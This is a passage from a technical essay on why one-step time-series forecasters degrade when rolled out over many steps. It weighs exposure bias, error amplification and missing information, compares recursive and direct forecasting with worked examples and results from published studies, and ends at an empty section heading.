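This does not contradict the earlier result. The quadratic argument used the upper limit, $eT$, for the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run. The actual chance can be much lower, for instance if the mistakes cluster in a few unusual runs. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. If it is 1% for a 100-step run, the extra cost is at most 1, even if the learner never recovers. They also trained imitators on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and performance, adjusted for task length, did not get worse as the task became longer.

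The quadratic growth can return if some of these conditions don't hold. With separate weights for each step, the number of candidate models grows so fast with $T$ that the limit becomes quadratic again. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can also grow with $T^2$. In the worst case, this is equally true for learners that can ask the expert what to do in the states they reach, so exposure bias can't be the reason for that growth.

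A one-step forecaster meets the condition on weights, since it uses the same network at every step, but it usually fails the others. Real series are noisy, the true rule is rarely among the candidates, and a numerical prediction is never exactly right, so a count of mistakes has no obvious meaning. Results for continuous actions, such as steering angles, are much less favourable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some problems any smooth, deterministic imitator does exponentially worse in use than on the recordings, even though the expert is smooth and the system damps disturbances. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid this. In theory, then, exposure bias can be anything from harmless to exponential, depending on the problem and the data.

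### Diagnostics from a weather model

Cai and Lin looked for the mismatch directly. They adapted Aurora to a region around Taiwan, trained it to predict one step, and compared its predictions with real weather states. The maps looked alike, but a small classifier could distinguish one-step predictions from real states with nearly 100% accuracy, using the summaries that Aurora's encoder computes.

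They also measured how far the predictions moved from real weather as a group, using the Fréchet Inception Distance. This treats the encoder's summaries of real and predicted states as two bell-shaped distributions, with means $\mu_r, \mu_p$ and covariances $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_p$:

$$\|\mu_r - \mu_p\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_p - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_p)^{1/2}\big).$$

The distance is zero if the means and covariances match. It rose from 0.007 at 6 hours to 0.085 at 24 hours, 0.552 at 96 hours and 1.105 at 168 hours. Finally, Cai and Lin had the model predict a distant time in a single pass. The error of this direct forecast grew more slowly than the rollout's. They interpret these results as signs of a loop in which prediction errors make the model's inputs less familiar, which leads to further errors.

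The classifier may be detecting differences too small to matter. Each weather state in this experiment contains about a million numbers. If the model shifted every number by 1% of its normal spread, and the numbers varied independently, their average would shift by ten times its chance variation, and a classifier would almost never be wrong. Neighbouring weather values are far from independent, so the real effect is less extreme. Yet a 1% shift might barely affect the next forecast. Retraining on generated inputs also doesn't necessarily help when they are easy to detect. In tests by Green and colleagues, generated inputs were easiest to recognize on the dataset where retraining on a fixed set of them backfired.

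A larger distance doesn't show that unfamiliar inputs cause forecast error, because the error may cause the distance to rise. The two also don't have to rise together. Realistic weather for the wrong day has a distance near zero and a very large error, while the long-run average has a smaller squared error but a large distance. The paper's table of distances and errors can't show how closely the two move together in a single model, because its values at 168 hours match different models. The near-surface temperature error of 2.609 degrees matches the value reported elsewhere for the fine-tuned model, but the distance of 1.105 matches the one-step model, whose error was 3.029 degrees.

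The direct forecast helps show the effect of feedback as a whole, but it removes two causes of error at once. A model that predicts day seven directly never receives a generated input, and it has no later steps to amplify an early mistake. A step-by-step model could therefore be less accurate than the direct forecast even if it handled real and generated states equally well.

The same difficulty affects other work that starts from exposure bias. In *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?*, Esmail, Russell and colleagues (2026) use a network to continue simulated earthquake recordings. The continuation gradually slips out of time with the true wave, which they attribute to exposure bias. Almost all of their improvement came from training the network to predict four blocks of the signal at once, which might help by reducing either mismatch or amplification.

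A cleaner test needs a simulated system, where an experimenter can apply the true rule to any physically possible state. At each step of the rollout, the experimenter runs the model and the true rule from the same generated state and records the difference between their outputs, which is the right-hand bracket in the equation at the start of this section. If this difference is larger than the model's one-step error on comparable true states, the excess is exposure bias. To test whether unfamiliarity itself causes the excess, the experimenter can also start the model from real states that are as far from the true state as the generated one is. If errors grow faster from the generated state than from these real states, the cause is something unnatural in the model's output and not only the size of its error.

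The chaotic-map experiments of Sangiorgio and colleagues come close to the first half of this test. Starting from slightly noisy values, their one-step network predicted the logistic map as far ahead as the true equations did, so there was little error left for exposure bias to explain. But that map has only one variable, and the training data cover its range densely. A weather model's rollout can much more easily reach a state with no close match in the training data.

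### Evidence from language models

Language researchers can run a version of this test more easily by giving a trained model the correct earlier words while it generates. Wu and colleagues did this for machine translation, where the second half of a translated sentence is often worse than the first. They scored each half by its overlap with a human translation.

| Translation | First half's lead, using the model's own words | First half's lead, using the correct words | Share of the lead removed |
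|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 1.78 | 1.46 | 18% |
| English to German | 1.30 | 1.07 | 18% |
| English to Chinese | 1.50 | 0.56 | 63% |

Feedback clearly caused some of the decline, but for two of the three language pairs, most of the decline remained without it. Wu and colleagues then trained models to write sentences backwards. The beginning of the sentence was still better than the end, although it should have been worse if feedback were the main cause, because these models write it last. In Japanese, whose sentence structure is largely the reverse of English, the end of the sentence was better in both directions. The position of the easy words mattered more than the order in which the model produced them. Similarly, the error of a direct forecast rises with lead time.

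He, Zhang and colleagues also doubted the usual account, in work first released in 2019 and later titled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They had language models continue either real text or their own text. The models did only slightly worse with their own text, and the damage did not seem to build up as they wrote. Arora, El Asri and colleagues argued in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) that errors do accumulate and lower the quality of the text, and that the usual one-step score can miss this accumulation. Esmail and colleagues repeat the point about one-step scores for physical signals. The disagreement may partly reflect the task. A model writing an open-ended story can recover from an odd sentence without returning to any particular text, because many continuations are acceptable, whereas a forecast has only one correct continuation.

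In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had language models keep a running total over many turns, and planted varying numbers of mistakes in the record of earlier turns. They checked only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an old mistake did not automatically make the new answer wrong. Models, including larger ones, still made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. Models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided the effect. The experiment varied the mistakes in the input while keeping the task the same, so it is better evidence of harm from reading one's own errors than a comparison between a rollout and a direct forecast.

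## Third explanation: the one-step model lacks information it needs later

In the first two explanations, the model makes a mistake, which then grows or leads to unfamiliar inputs. A rollout can also go wrong because the inputs leave out part of the system's state, even if the one-step model is the best possible one for those inputs, shrinks errors at every step and never receives an unusual value.

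### The best one-step model can give a poor rollout

Suppose a hidden quantity follows $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + \text{noise}$, and we can observe only $y_t = x_t + \text{measurement noise}$. All these quantities have mean zero. We scale $y$ to have variance 1, of which $x$ contributes 0.8 and the measurement noise 0.2. The model uses only the latest measurement and forecasts $c\,y_t$.

The best $c$ is the covariance of input and target divided by the variance of the input. The measurement noise is independent from step to step, so two successive measurements have only the hidden quantity in common:

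$$c_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y_{t+1}, y_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(y_t)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{1} = 0.72.$$

A five-step rollout multiplies by 0.72 five times, which gives $0.72^5 = 0.193$. For a direct forecast of the fifth step, the hidden quantity decays by $0.9^5 = 0.590$, and the best coefficient is $0.590 \times 0.8 = 0.472$. The mean squared error of a five-step forecast $c\,y_t$ is

$$1 - 2(0.472)\,c + c^2 = 0.777 + (c - 0.472)^2.$$

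The best forecast therefore has an error of 0.777. The rollout has $0.777 + 0.279^2 = 0.855$, which is 10% more.

| Lead time | Rollout's coefficient | Best coefficient | Rollout's extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.518 | 0.648 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.472 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.279 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.097 | 0.9% |

The best five-step coefficient is $0.8 \times 0.9^5$, and the rollout's is $0.8^5 \times 0.9^5$. A measurement deserves a discount of 0.8 because a fifth of its variance is noise. The rollout applies that discount again at every step, to predictions from which the noise has already been discounted. (The extra error shrinks again at long lead times because both forecasts approach the average.)

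More data would not help, since 0.72 is exactly right for one step. The model damps errors because it multiplies them by 0.72 at each step. Its predictions are closer to zero than the measurements they come from, so they stay well within the range of the training data.

Zhang and Yi (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Error-Contaminated Time Series Data under Autoregressive Models*, prove that measurement noise multiplies the fitted one-step coefficient by the share of the observed variance that comes from the true signal, and they extend the result to models with several past values. The effect can be large in real data. In *Modeling noisy time series*, which analyses recordings of physiological tremor, a first-order model has a coefficient of 0.443 if it ignores measurement noise and 0.882 if it allows for it. The same effect produced the nearly equal weights that Dive into Deep Learning's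 four-input model learned from a noisy sine wave.

Missing information can also make a rollout decay too slowly. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two hidden variables, only one of which the forecaster measures. The system's decay rate is 0.9 per step, but the best one-step coefficient is 0.99 because the unmeasured variable keeps pushing the measured one in the same direction. After twenty steps, the rollout's coefficient is still 0.80, while the best twenty-step coefficient is 0.37.

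### What one-step training leaves undetermined

Green and colleagues use this kind of failure to make a general argument about recursive forecasting. Their first result concerns inputs that never occur in the data, on which one-step training never scores the model. Suppose the best one-step model is given an observed window, and its prediction produces a window $z$ that no observed data could contain. A second model could be identical except near $z$, where it returns an arbitrary number. Both models have the same one-step error, even with unlimited data, but their two-step forecasts can differ by any amount.

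Missing information can lead even the best one-step model to such a window. If the inputs contain the full state and the system has no randomness, the best one-step model is exact and produces only windows that the real system also produces. If something is missing, the model predicts an average of the possible outcomes, and that average may never occur. For example, a heater might draw either 0 or 2 kilowatts, controlled by a thermostat whose state isn't in the model's inputs. The best forecast may then be 1 kilowatt, but the training data contain no examples of what follows a reading of 1 kilowatt. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) makes the related point that a simulator's learned dynamics can reach states that the true system never reaches.

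Taken alone, this result is close to the second explanation. It adds a reason why a rollout reaches unfamiliar inputs, but little evidence of how much those inputs increase the error. A trained network's outputs aren't arbitrary for inputs between the values it has seen, and 1 kilowatt lies between 0 and 2, so its prediction there may be adequate.

### One input with two correct answers

The second result concerns inputs that do occur in the training data, so it departs further from the usual account. Green and colleagues illustrate it with a series in which each value repeats the one from three steps earlier, $y_{t+1} = y_{t-2}$. The model's input is only the last two values, so it never includes the one needed for the prediction. They consider three histories.

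| Last three values, latest first | What the model sees | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 1, −1 | (1, 1) | −1 |
| 0, 1, −1 | (0, 1) | −1 |

If the first two histories are equally common, the forecast with the lowest squared error after (1, 1) is 0. After (0, 1) it is −1. A rollout from (1, 1) therefore predicts 0 first, which makes its window (0, 1), and then predicts −1, which would be correct if (0, 1) had been observed. But the true second value is 1 for both histories that begin with (1, 1), because the second step repeats the older of the two values in the original window, so the rollout is wrong by 2. A direct two-step forecast from the same window would be exactly right, even though the two possible next values are equally likely.

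The state (0, 1) was in the training data, so no test for unfamiliar inputs would flag it. But an observed 0 identifies the third history, whereas a generated 0 means only that the model's input did not determine whether the value should be 1 or −1.

Adding generated inputs to the training data does not solve this by itself. The dataset already contains an example in which (0, 1) leads to −1, and self-fed training would add one in which (0, 1) leads to 1. If the two are equally common, the best single prediction is 0, which is wrong by 1 both times. Green and colleagues propose also giving the model the *provenance* of its inputs, in the simplest case a tag that marks each value as observed or generated. The model can then predict −1 when both values are observed and 1 when the first is generated.

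They also derive how much a tag can help. Write $Z$ for the numbers in the window, $P$ for the tag and $Y$ for the target. With the best possible model in each case, adding the tag lowers the mean squared error by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z, P] \,\big|\, Z\big)\big].$$

The gain from the tag is a measure of how much the best forecast varies from tag to tag among cases with the same numbers. In the toy case, the best forecasts are 1 and −1, so the tag lowers the error from 1 to 0. If every case has the same tag, the gain is zero.

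The conflict in the toy case also arises more generally, which matters because two windows of twenty real-valued measurements will almost never match exactly. In the noisy series from the start of this section, the right multiplier is 0.72 for a measurement and 0.9 for a prediction. A model with a tag could use 0.72 once and 0.9 four times, which gives the best five-step coefficient, $0.72 \times 0.9^4 = 0.472$. A model without a tag must use the same multiplier for both. A multiplier of 0.86 would be right at five steps, but its one-step error would be 4% above the best.

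A similar idea appeared earlier in work on models that act. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) warns that a sequence model can treat its own action as evidence about a hidden cause, as if someone who knew that cause had chosen the action. A load forecaster without temperature data could make a similar mistake. It might predict a high load for noon, treat that prediction as evidence of a heatwave, and raise its forecast for the afternoon.

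### Splitting the error into three parts

Green and colleagues measure the error on generated inputs against an ideal model that knows both the numbers and the tags, and divide it into three parts, none of which can be negative. The first arises because the original model was fitted to observed inputs. Refitting the same type of model as well as possible to the generated inputs would remove it. The second arises because that type of model can't express relationships that a more flexible one could. The third arises because the model lacks information that only the tags provide. Some information from the original observations may survive in neither the numbers nor the tags, and losing it adds error beyond these three parts.

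Green and colleagues call the first part the mismatch between teacher forcing and rollout. The name suggests unfamiliar inputs, but missing information can also contribute to this part. In the noisy series, the generated input for the fifth step is $0.72^4 = 0.269$ times the last measurement. The original model multiplies this input by 0.72. A model refitted to these inputs would multiply it by 1.76, which gives 0.472 times the last measurement, the best coefficient. The whole 10% of extra error therefore counts as mismatch, although no input was unfamiliar. So an improvement after retraining on generated inputs is consistent with both the second explanation and the third.

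### Retraining on a fixed set of generated inputs

To measure how much refitting recovers, Green and colleagues used one series from each of three datasets: Mackey–Glass, a simulated chaotic series; ETTh1, hourly temperatures of an electricity transformer; and Weather, a set of meteorological measurements. They trained a small network with teacher forcing to predict the next value from the last twenty, ran it for up to twenty steps, and saved the windows it generated. They then trained new networks of the same type to predict the true next value from those saved windows, some with tags and some without. Because the windows were fixed, a new network could improve only by predicting more accurately from them, not by changing the rollout to produce easier inputs.

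On Mackey–Glass and Weather, the new networks often matched or beat the original. On ETTh1 they did much worse.

If unfamiliar inputs were the whole problem, training on those inputs should have helped, most of all on ETTh1, where generated windows were easiest to tell from real ones. Green and colleagues therefore conclude that predicting from generated inputs can be a different task from ordinary one-step prediction, rather than the same task with shifted inputs.

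The ETTh1 result is stronger evidence that simple retraining fails than that the model lacks information. A new network of the same type could in principle have copied the original, so the best refitted network can't be worse. This holds however much information is missing, because the first part of the decomposition is never negative. The fitting must therefore have gone wrong, or the data must have changed between training and testing. Both are plausible. The training segment covers 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months, and the test segment begins almost three months after it ends. The new networks' training task was also noisier, because a window of predictions contains less information about the next value than a window of measurements does.

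The tags made little difference in this experiment. If each lead time had its own network, as the description suggests, they could not have helped. Every window at a given lead time has its generated values in the same positions, so the tags are identical and the formula above gives a gain of zero. A fairer test would combine observed and generated windows in one training set. Green and colleagues did this in separate scheduled-sampling experiments, with mixed results.

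The study is a workshop paper, and its networks have a single layer of 128 units. A recurrent version showed the same pattern, but three series are limited evidence about forecasting in general. The experiments also didn't vary how much information was missing, so they can't show that the failures depend on that amount.

### Lengthening the history

A more direct test is to give the model a longer history while keeping the training scheme fixed. Earlier values can supply information that the present one lacks. In the toy case, a third value would remove the ambiguity. If missing information causes the rollout's extra error, a longer history should reduce that error. If unfamiliar inputs are the cause, we have no particular reason to expect a longer history to help, and it may hurt because the model then takes more of its own predictions as input.

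Suppose the one-step model for the noisy series uses the last two measurements. The formula of Zhang and Yi gives coefficients of 0.526 and 0.269. The rollout's squared error at five steps falls from 0.855 to 0.772, while the error of the best direct forecast falls only from 0.777 to 0.762. The rollout's excess over the direct forecast drops from 10% to 1.4%. Some excess would remain with any fixed window, because the best forecast gives some weight to every past measurement. *Estimation in autoregressive model with measurement error* (2011) identifies such a series as an ARMA(1,1) process. With the whole past as input, the rollout and the direct forecast are identical.

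In *On the Benefits of Memory for Modeling Time-Dependent PDEs*, Buitrago Ruiz, Marwah and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on simulated physical fields, including solutions of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model of wave patterns in fluids and chemical reactions. They varied the resolution of the grids on which they recorded the waves, because a coarse grid misses the short ones. They trained every network with teacher forcing. The table gives the error of 25-step simulations relative to the size of the field, at one of the viscosities they tested.

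| Grid points | Current field only | Last four fields | All earlier fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.446 | 0.308 | 0.108 |
| 64 | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.011 |
| 128 | 0.004 | 0.052 | 0.005 |

On the coarsest grid, full memory cut the error by three quarters. On the finest grid, where the current field contained nearly all the information needed, full memory gave no benefit, and the network given four fields did far worse than the one given a single field. Earlier studies had concluded that networks do best with the current field alone, but Buitrago Ruiz and colleagues could reproduce this result only at high resolution.

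Greater capacity does not explain the gain. A network without memory but with eight times as many weights still had an error of 0.346 on the coarsest grid. When Buitrago Ruiz and colleagues varied only how far back the memory reached, the error fell as the reach grew. Memory also helped with noisy inputs, as it did with coarse grids. In a simulated two-dimensional fluid with strong input noise, the network without memory had an error about 50% higher than the one with memory.

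The network with full memory and the memoryless network both started from one measured field and then took only their own output as input. The advantage of memory presumably comes from keeping that first field available, where the memoryless network overwrites it after one step, and from having learned on true histories how the invisible short waves affect the visible ones. The test does not fully isolate this explanation, because memory can also make each single step more accurate, and smaller one-step errors lead to smaller rollout errors under any of the three explanations.

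*Predicting Time-Dependent Flow Over Complex Geometries Using Operator Networks* (2025) compares input histories of 1 to 16 steps and reports both one-step and rollout error. The one-step error was virtually identical for all of them. In rollouts, longer histories delayed the growth of error by a few steps, but the error curves were similar after about step 20. The latest field evidently contained most of the information the network could use, so the growth of error in that flow needs another explanation. *How Much Memory Do We Need?* (2026) introduces a network that adjusts how much weight it gives to memory according to the observation conditions.

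Comparing trained networks with each other still doesn't show how much of their error comes from missing information and how much from poor learning. *Spatial Context or Memory?* (Kong, 2026) therefore compares each network's error with the lowest error that any model could reach from the same inputs. For a simulated linear field, this limit has an exact formula, and the trained networks came within 1% of it, so almost all their error came from missing information or noise.

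Kong's networks forecast each lead time directly, without feeding predictions back, yet the information they needed changed with lead time. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, at least when the network received readings only from nearby sensors, adding eight past snapshots removed a larger share of the error at eight steps than at one. In the other fields, it removed a smaller share at eight steps. The difference shrank when Kong damped the equation and disappeared once small errors no longer grew, which suggests that amplification makes unseen details matter more at later steps. Kong also gave the networks a fixed number of sensor readings to divide between a longer history and a wider area. In a simulated flow governed by Burgers' equation, the division that was best for one step had 13.5 times the lowest error achieved at eight steps. A model chosen for its one-step accuracy can therefore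 have the wrong inputs for a long forecast, even before its predictions are fed back.

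## Skipping the feedback: forecasting distant steps directly

A direct forecast doesn't use the model's own predictions as inputs, so it cannot suffer from exposure bias. Why, then, would anyone feed predictions back?

One reason is that a distant step can be much harder to learn than the next one. The logistic map computes each value from the previous one with a parabola. The value ten steps ahead is still an exact function of the present value, but that function is a polynomial of degree 1,024, and its graph swings up and down many times between 0 and 1. A one-step model learns a single hump and reuses it ten times, whereas a direct model has to learn every swing from data. (In a system that damps disturbances the opposite can happen, because the best distant forecast is then close to a flat line.)

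### From 95 feedback steps to none

Suppose a utility wants hourly load forecasts for the next 96 hours. How often the model takes its own predictions as input depends on whether the utility uses an ordinary rollout, a block-wise rollout or either kind of direct forecast.

| Method | Network runs | Times predictions become inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One-step rollout | 96 | 95 |
| Rollout in blocks of 16 | 6 | 5 |
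| Rollout in blocks of 64 | 2 | 1 |
| One network for all 96 steps | 1 | 0 |
| A separate network for each step | 96 | 0 |

Longer blocks give the model fewer chances to make new errors on generated inputs, but they don't reduce how much the system amplifies existing errors. If the system enlarges errors by 10% per step, an error in the input will be about 4.6 times as large after 16 steps, whether an accurate model predicts those steps in one jump or in sixteen.

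### Efficiency when the model class is right

Somalwar and colleagues compared the approaches mathematically for linear systems of the form

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ a known input such as heating power, $w$ a random shock, $y$ the measurement and $v$ the measurement noise. The system is stable, so the effect of any shock dies out. Every model in the comparison uses only the latest measurement and the inputs. Leaving the inputs aside, a one-step model is a matrix $G$, and its rollout forecasts $G^h y_t$ at lead time $h$.

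There are three ways to fit such a forecast. One-step training chooses the $G$ that best predicts $y_{t+1}$. Training on a multi-step loss chooses the $G$ whose powers $G, G^2, \ldots, G^H$ together best predict the next $H$ values. A direct model fits a separate matrix for each lead time instead of using powers of $G$.

Suppose first that the measurement contains the whole state and no noise, so that the model class is right. All three methods then reach the best possible forecast with unlimited data. With $N$ observations, each has some extra error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. For a single variable with coefficient $a$, no inputs and shocks of variance $\sigma^2$, the formulas of Somalwar and colleagues reduce to

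$$\text{rollout: } \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,h^2 a^{2(h-1)}, \qquad \text{direct: } \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1 + 3a^2 + 5a^4 + \dots + (2h-1)\,a^{2(h-1)}\right).$$

The table gives this extra error in units of $\sigma^2/N$.

| Lead time | Rollout, $a=0.5$ | Direct, $a=0.5$ | Rollout, $a=0.9$ | Direct, $a=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 48.2 |

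The rollout does better because it builds in the fact that the system's 24-step coefficient is the 24th power of its one-step coefficient. With $a = 0.5$, that power is practically zero even if the estimate of $a$ is somewhat off. The direct model has to estimate the 24-step coefficient from noisy data. Its targets are also noisier than one-step targets, since a value 24 steps ahead contains 24 shocks. Neighbouring training examples share most of those shocks, so they carry less information than the same number of independent examples would.

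The odd numbers from 1 to $2h-1$ add up to $h^2$, so the two formulas agree at $a = 1$. For any smaller positive $a$, the direct error is larger at every step after the first. With a single variable, the gap therefore closes as the system's memory gets longer. With several variables, Somalwar and colleagues found that the gap can persist if any part of the system decays quickly.

A one-step model trained on a multi-step loss ranks second. It also uses the powers, which gives it an advantage over the direct model, but it learns from the same noisy distant targets as that model. It can't beat one-step training here because, with normally distributed shocks, one-step least squares already attains the minimum variance in large samples. Simulations of a two-variable system with a five-step horizon gave the same ranking, averaged over 2,500 datasets.

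How much this matters depends on the amount of data. With $a = 0.9$ and 1,000 observations, the shocks alone cause an error of $5.2\sigma^2$ at 24 steps. The rollout adds about 0.1% to that, and the direct model adds about 0.9%. The direct model's penalty is larger for models with many weights and grows with the horizon. In systems with inputs, part of the penalty comes from Somalwar and colleagues' set-up, which lets the direct model's forecast for each hour depend on inputs from later hours and so gives it extra coefficients to estimate.

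### Bias when the measurements are incomplete

If the measurements omit part of the state or contain noise, more data can't remove all of the extra error. Somalwar and colleagues use "bias" for the error that remains with unlimited data. The methods' order reverses when they are ranked by bias. Direct models have the lowest bias, one-step models trained on a multi-step loss come second, and one-step training has the highest.

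The proof assumes unlimited data. The direct model is then the best of all possible sets of $H$ matrices. Training on the multi-step loss finds the best set only among those made up of the powers of a single matrix. One-step training also produces a set of powers, but it chooses the matrix that best predicts the first step, and the powers of that matrix need not predict the later steps well.

The size of the gap depends on the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of a matrix's eigenvalues, which sets how fast repeated multiplication by the matrix grows or decays in the long run. In the two-variable example from the third explanation, the system's matrix is

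$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix},$$

and the forecaster sees only the first variable, with some noise. The system's decay rate of 0.9 is the spectral radius of $A$, and the rollout's 0.99 is that of the fitted one-step coefficient, which it applies again at every step.

The next table shows the errors in the example for a 20-step horizon with unlimited data. Each is a mean squared error divided by the variance of the measurements, so a constant forecast of the average has an error of 1.

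| Method | Coefficient at 1 step | Coefficient at 20 steps | Error at 1 step | Error at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step training | 0.989 | 0.80 | 0.0220 | 1.05 |
| One-step model, 20-step loss | 0.960 | 0.45 | 0.0228 | 0.87 |
| Direct models | 0.989 | 0.37 | 0.0220 | 0.86 |

At 20 steps, the rollout of the best one-step model is less accurate than a constant forecast. Training the same kind of model on the 20-step loss removes nearly all of the excess error but raises the one-step error by about 4%. So in this example, the choice of loss matters much more than the choice between rollout and direct forecast.

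Somalwar and colleagues also simulated a small nonlinear system, with 200 datasets of 300 observations each and horizons from 5 to 25 steps. Both rankings held there too, one under full observation and the other under partial observation. However, the theory covers only models that use no history, and a longer input window would reduce the rollout's bias, as it did for the noisy series in the third explanation.

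### The rule about bias and variance

Long before these proofs, forecasters had a rule of thumb that rollouts have higher bias and lower variance than direct forecasts. Variance here means how much the fitted model would change with a different training sample. Souhaib Ben Taieb and co-authors developed the argument in the 2010s. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) cites their work for the conclusion that the better strategy has to be determined empirically for each problem, as part of choosing the model. It also describes compromises that go back to the 1990s. One makes a recursive forecast and then fits a direct model to its errors. Another keeps the one-step model but chooses its weights to minimize the error of the rollout, as in the middle row of the table above.

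Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) compared rollouts with direct forecasts on 170 monthly series for the US economy, using linear models. Rollouts were usually more accurate, especially when the models could use many past values, and their advantage grew with lead time. This fits the theory if long histories supplied most of the missing information, because rollouts would then have little remaining bias and their lower variance would make them more accurate.

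Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, dispute the rule of thumb. They split the error into unavoidable noise, a structural gap (the bias of the best model in the class) and estimation variance. They claim that the structural gap is the same for both strategies when the models are linear, whatever the data, but that either strategy can have the larger gap when the models are nonlinear. They also claim that the rollout's variance equals the one-step variance times an amplification factor, so it can exceed the variance of direct forecasting.

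The proof of the first claim covers a model with two past values that forecasts two steps ahead. Applying $\hat{y}_{t+1} = b_1 y_t + b_2 y_{t-1}$ twice gives

$$\hat{y}_{t+2} = (b_1^2 + b_2)\,y_t + b_1 b_2\,y_{t-1}.$$

For the rollout to match a direct model with coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$, $b_1$ must solve $b_1^3 - c_1 b_1 + c_2 = 0$. A cubic equation always has a real solution, so for every direct model there is a one-step model whose rollout matches it.

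The claim does not hold for all linear models, although it holds in the case that Green and colleagues prove. It fails for a model that uses a single past value, because rolling the model out gives a two-step coefficient of $b^2$, which cannot be negative. For example, the series $y_{t+2} = -0.5\,y_t + \text{noise}$ has a cycle of about four steps. A direct model with the coefficient −0.5 removes a quarter of its variance, while the best rollout has $b = 0$ and removes none.

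Even there, the proof shows only that a matching one-step model exists, and one-step training may not find it. In the noisy series of the third explanation, a coefficient of 0.86 would match the best five-step forecast, but one-step training gives 0.72. A model that matches at one lead time may also be wrong at others, which is why the 20-step loss in the table above still left a small bias.

The second claim has a better basis. If a one-step model contains the product $y_t y_{t-1}$, then applying it twice produces terms in $y_t^2$ and $y_t^2 y_{t-1}$, which a direct model of the same form does not have. A rollout can therefore represent some relationships that the direct model can't. But it still has only three adjustable numbers to set five coefficients, so it also misses some that the direct model can represent. (The paper's printed formulas for two of the five are wrong, since they don't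 reduce to the linear case when the product term is zero. The argument doesn't depend on them.)

Green and colleagues tested this on ETTm1, a set of measurements taken from an electricity transformer every 15 minutes. Their networks read the last 50 values and forecast two steps ahead, using one hidden layer of two units to limit their capacity. They trained networks for both strategies with 50 random seeds at each of several sample sizes. With large samples, the recursive network had a lower average error than the direct one on both training and test data. The recursive network's test error also varied more from seed to seed at every sample size.

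However, the recursive network in this test ran for two steps during training, and its loss covered both, so it belongs in the middle row of the table above. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary one-step training has low bias. The networks' small size also gives recursion an advantage. Both have just over 100 weights, but the recursive network uses its two hidden units once per step, while the direct network must produce both forecasts from one pair of hidden values. The spread of test scores over random seeds is also only a rough proxy for estimation variance, since it partly reflects the initial weights.

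The two papers agree more than their main conclusions suggest. In simulations with linear models, Green and colleagues found that recursive forecasts tended to do better when the system had large random shocks, and direct forecasts when measurement noise was large, as Somalwar and colleagues would predict. The rule of thumb holds best for linear models trained to predict one step ahead, and is of little use for a nonlinear network trained on its own rollout.

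### What time-series foundation models do

A time-series foundation model is a network trained on a very large collection of series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. Most of these models group consecutive values into patches and treat each patch as one unit. The early ones usually forecast one patch at a time, feeding each predicted patch back in to obtain the next. By October 2026, forecasting the whole horizon in a single pass had become the dominant practice, according to *HART* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

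Toto 1.0, a model from the monitoring company Datadog, needed up to 16 rounds of feedback to forecast 1,024 steps. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) replaced these with a single pass, citing speed and compounding errors. Google's TimesFM also dropped feedback. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), TimesFM-3 produces the whole horizon at once in output patches of 64 values. *Kairos* (2025) still uses feedback but forecasts several patches in parallel in each round.

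Models that forecast many steps in a single pass are usually trained with contiguous patch masking, which hides runs of neighbouring patches in the training series. The network learns to fill them in from the patches that remain visible. To make a forecast, the user appends empty placeholder patches to the observed series, and the network fills those in. However, a patch hidden to create a long gap during training is also missing from the history of every later forecast in the same series. To avoid this, *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) uses separate placeholders for the forecasts, so the observed values stay visible to later forecasts. Its models, released by the company Mistral, forecast up to 1,024 steps in one pass.

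Feedback is still used at very long horizons. Timestral forecasts beyond 1,024 steps in blocks, using its median forecast for one block as input for the next. On artificial mixtures of waves, Khwaja and colleagues found that single-pass forecasts were generally stable up to about 768 steps, and they use block-wise feedback beyond that to limit drift. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) put their own model's limit at roughly 2,000 steps, also on an artificial signal, and suggest feedback for longer forecasts. A direct forecast can therefore also deteriorate, simply because the lead time is far outside the range the network was trained on.

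Recurrent networks can still lose information step by step in a single pass, because the hidden state has to advance through the placeholders one at a time, and these contain no new observations. Lin and colleagues trained a recurrent network called RWKV-7 in this way, and its forecast of an artificial wave shrank towards the average. A Transformer, in which each placeholder can draw on the observed patches directly, showed no such collapse after the same training. In 11 of the recurrent network's 12 layers, the updates to the hidden state were smaller over the placeholders than over the history, which is consistent with a gradual loss of information but does not prove it. Alternating the two kinds of layer lowered the error on long-horizon benchmark tasks from 0.770 to 0.752, on a scale where repeating the last season's values scores 1.

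### How long should a block be?

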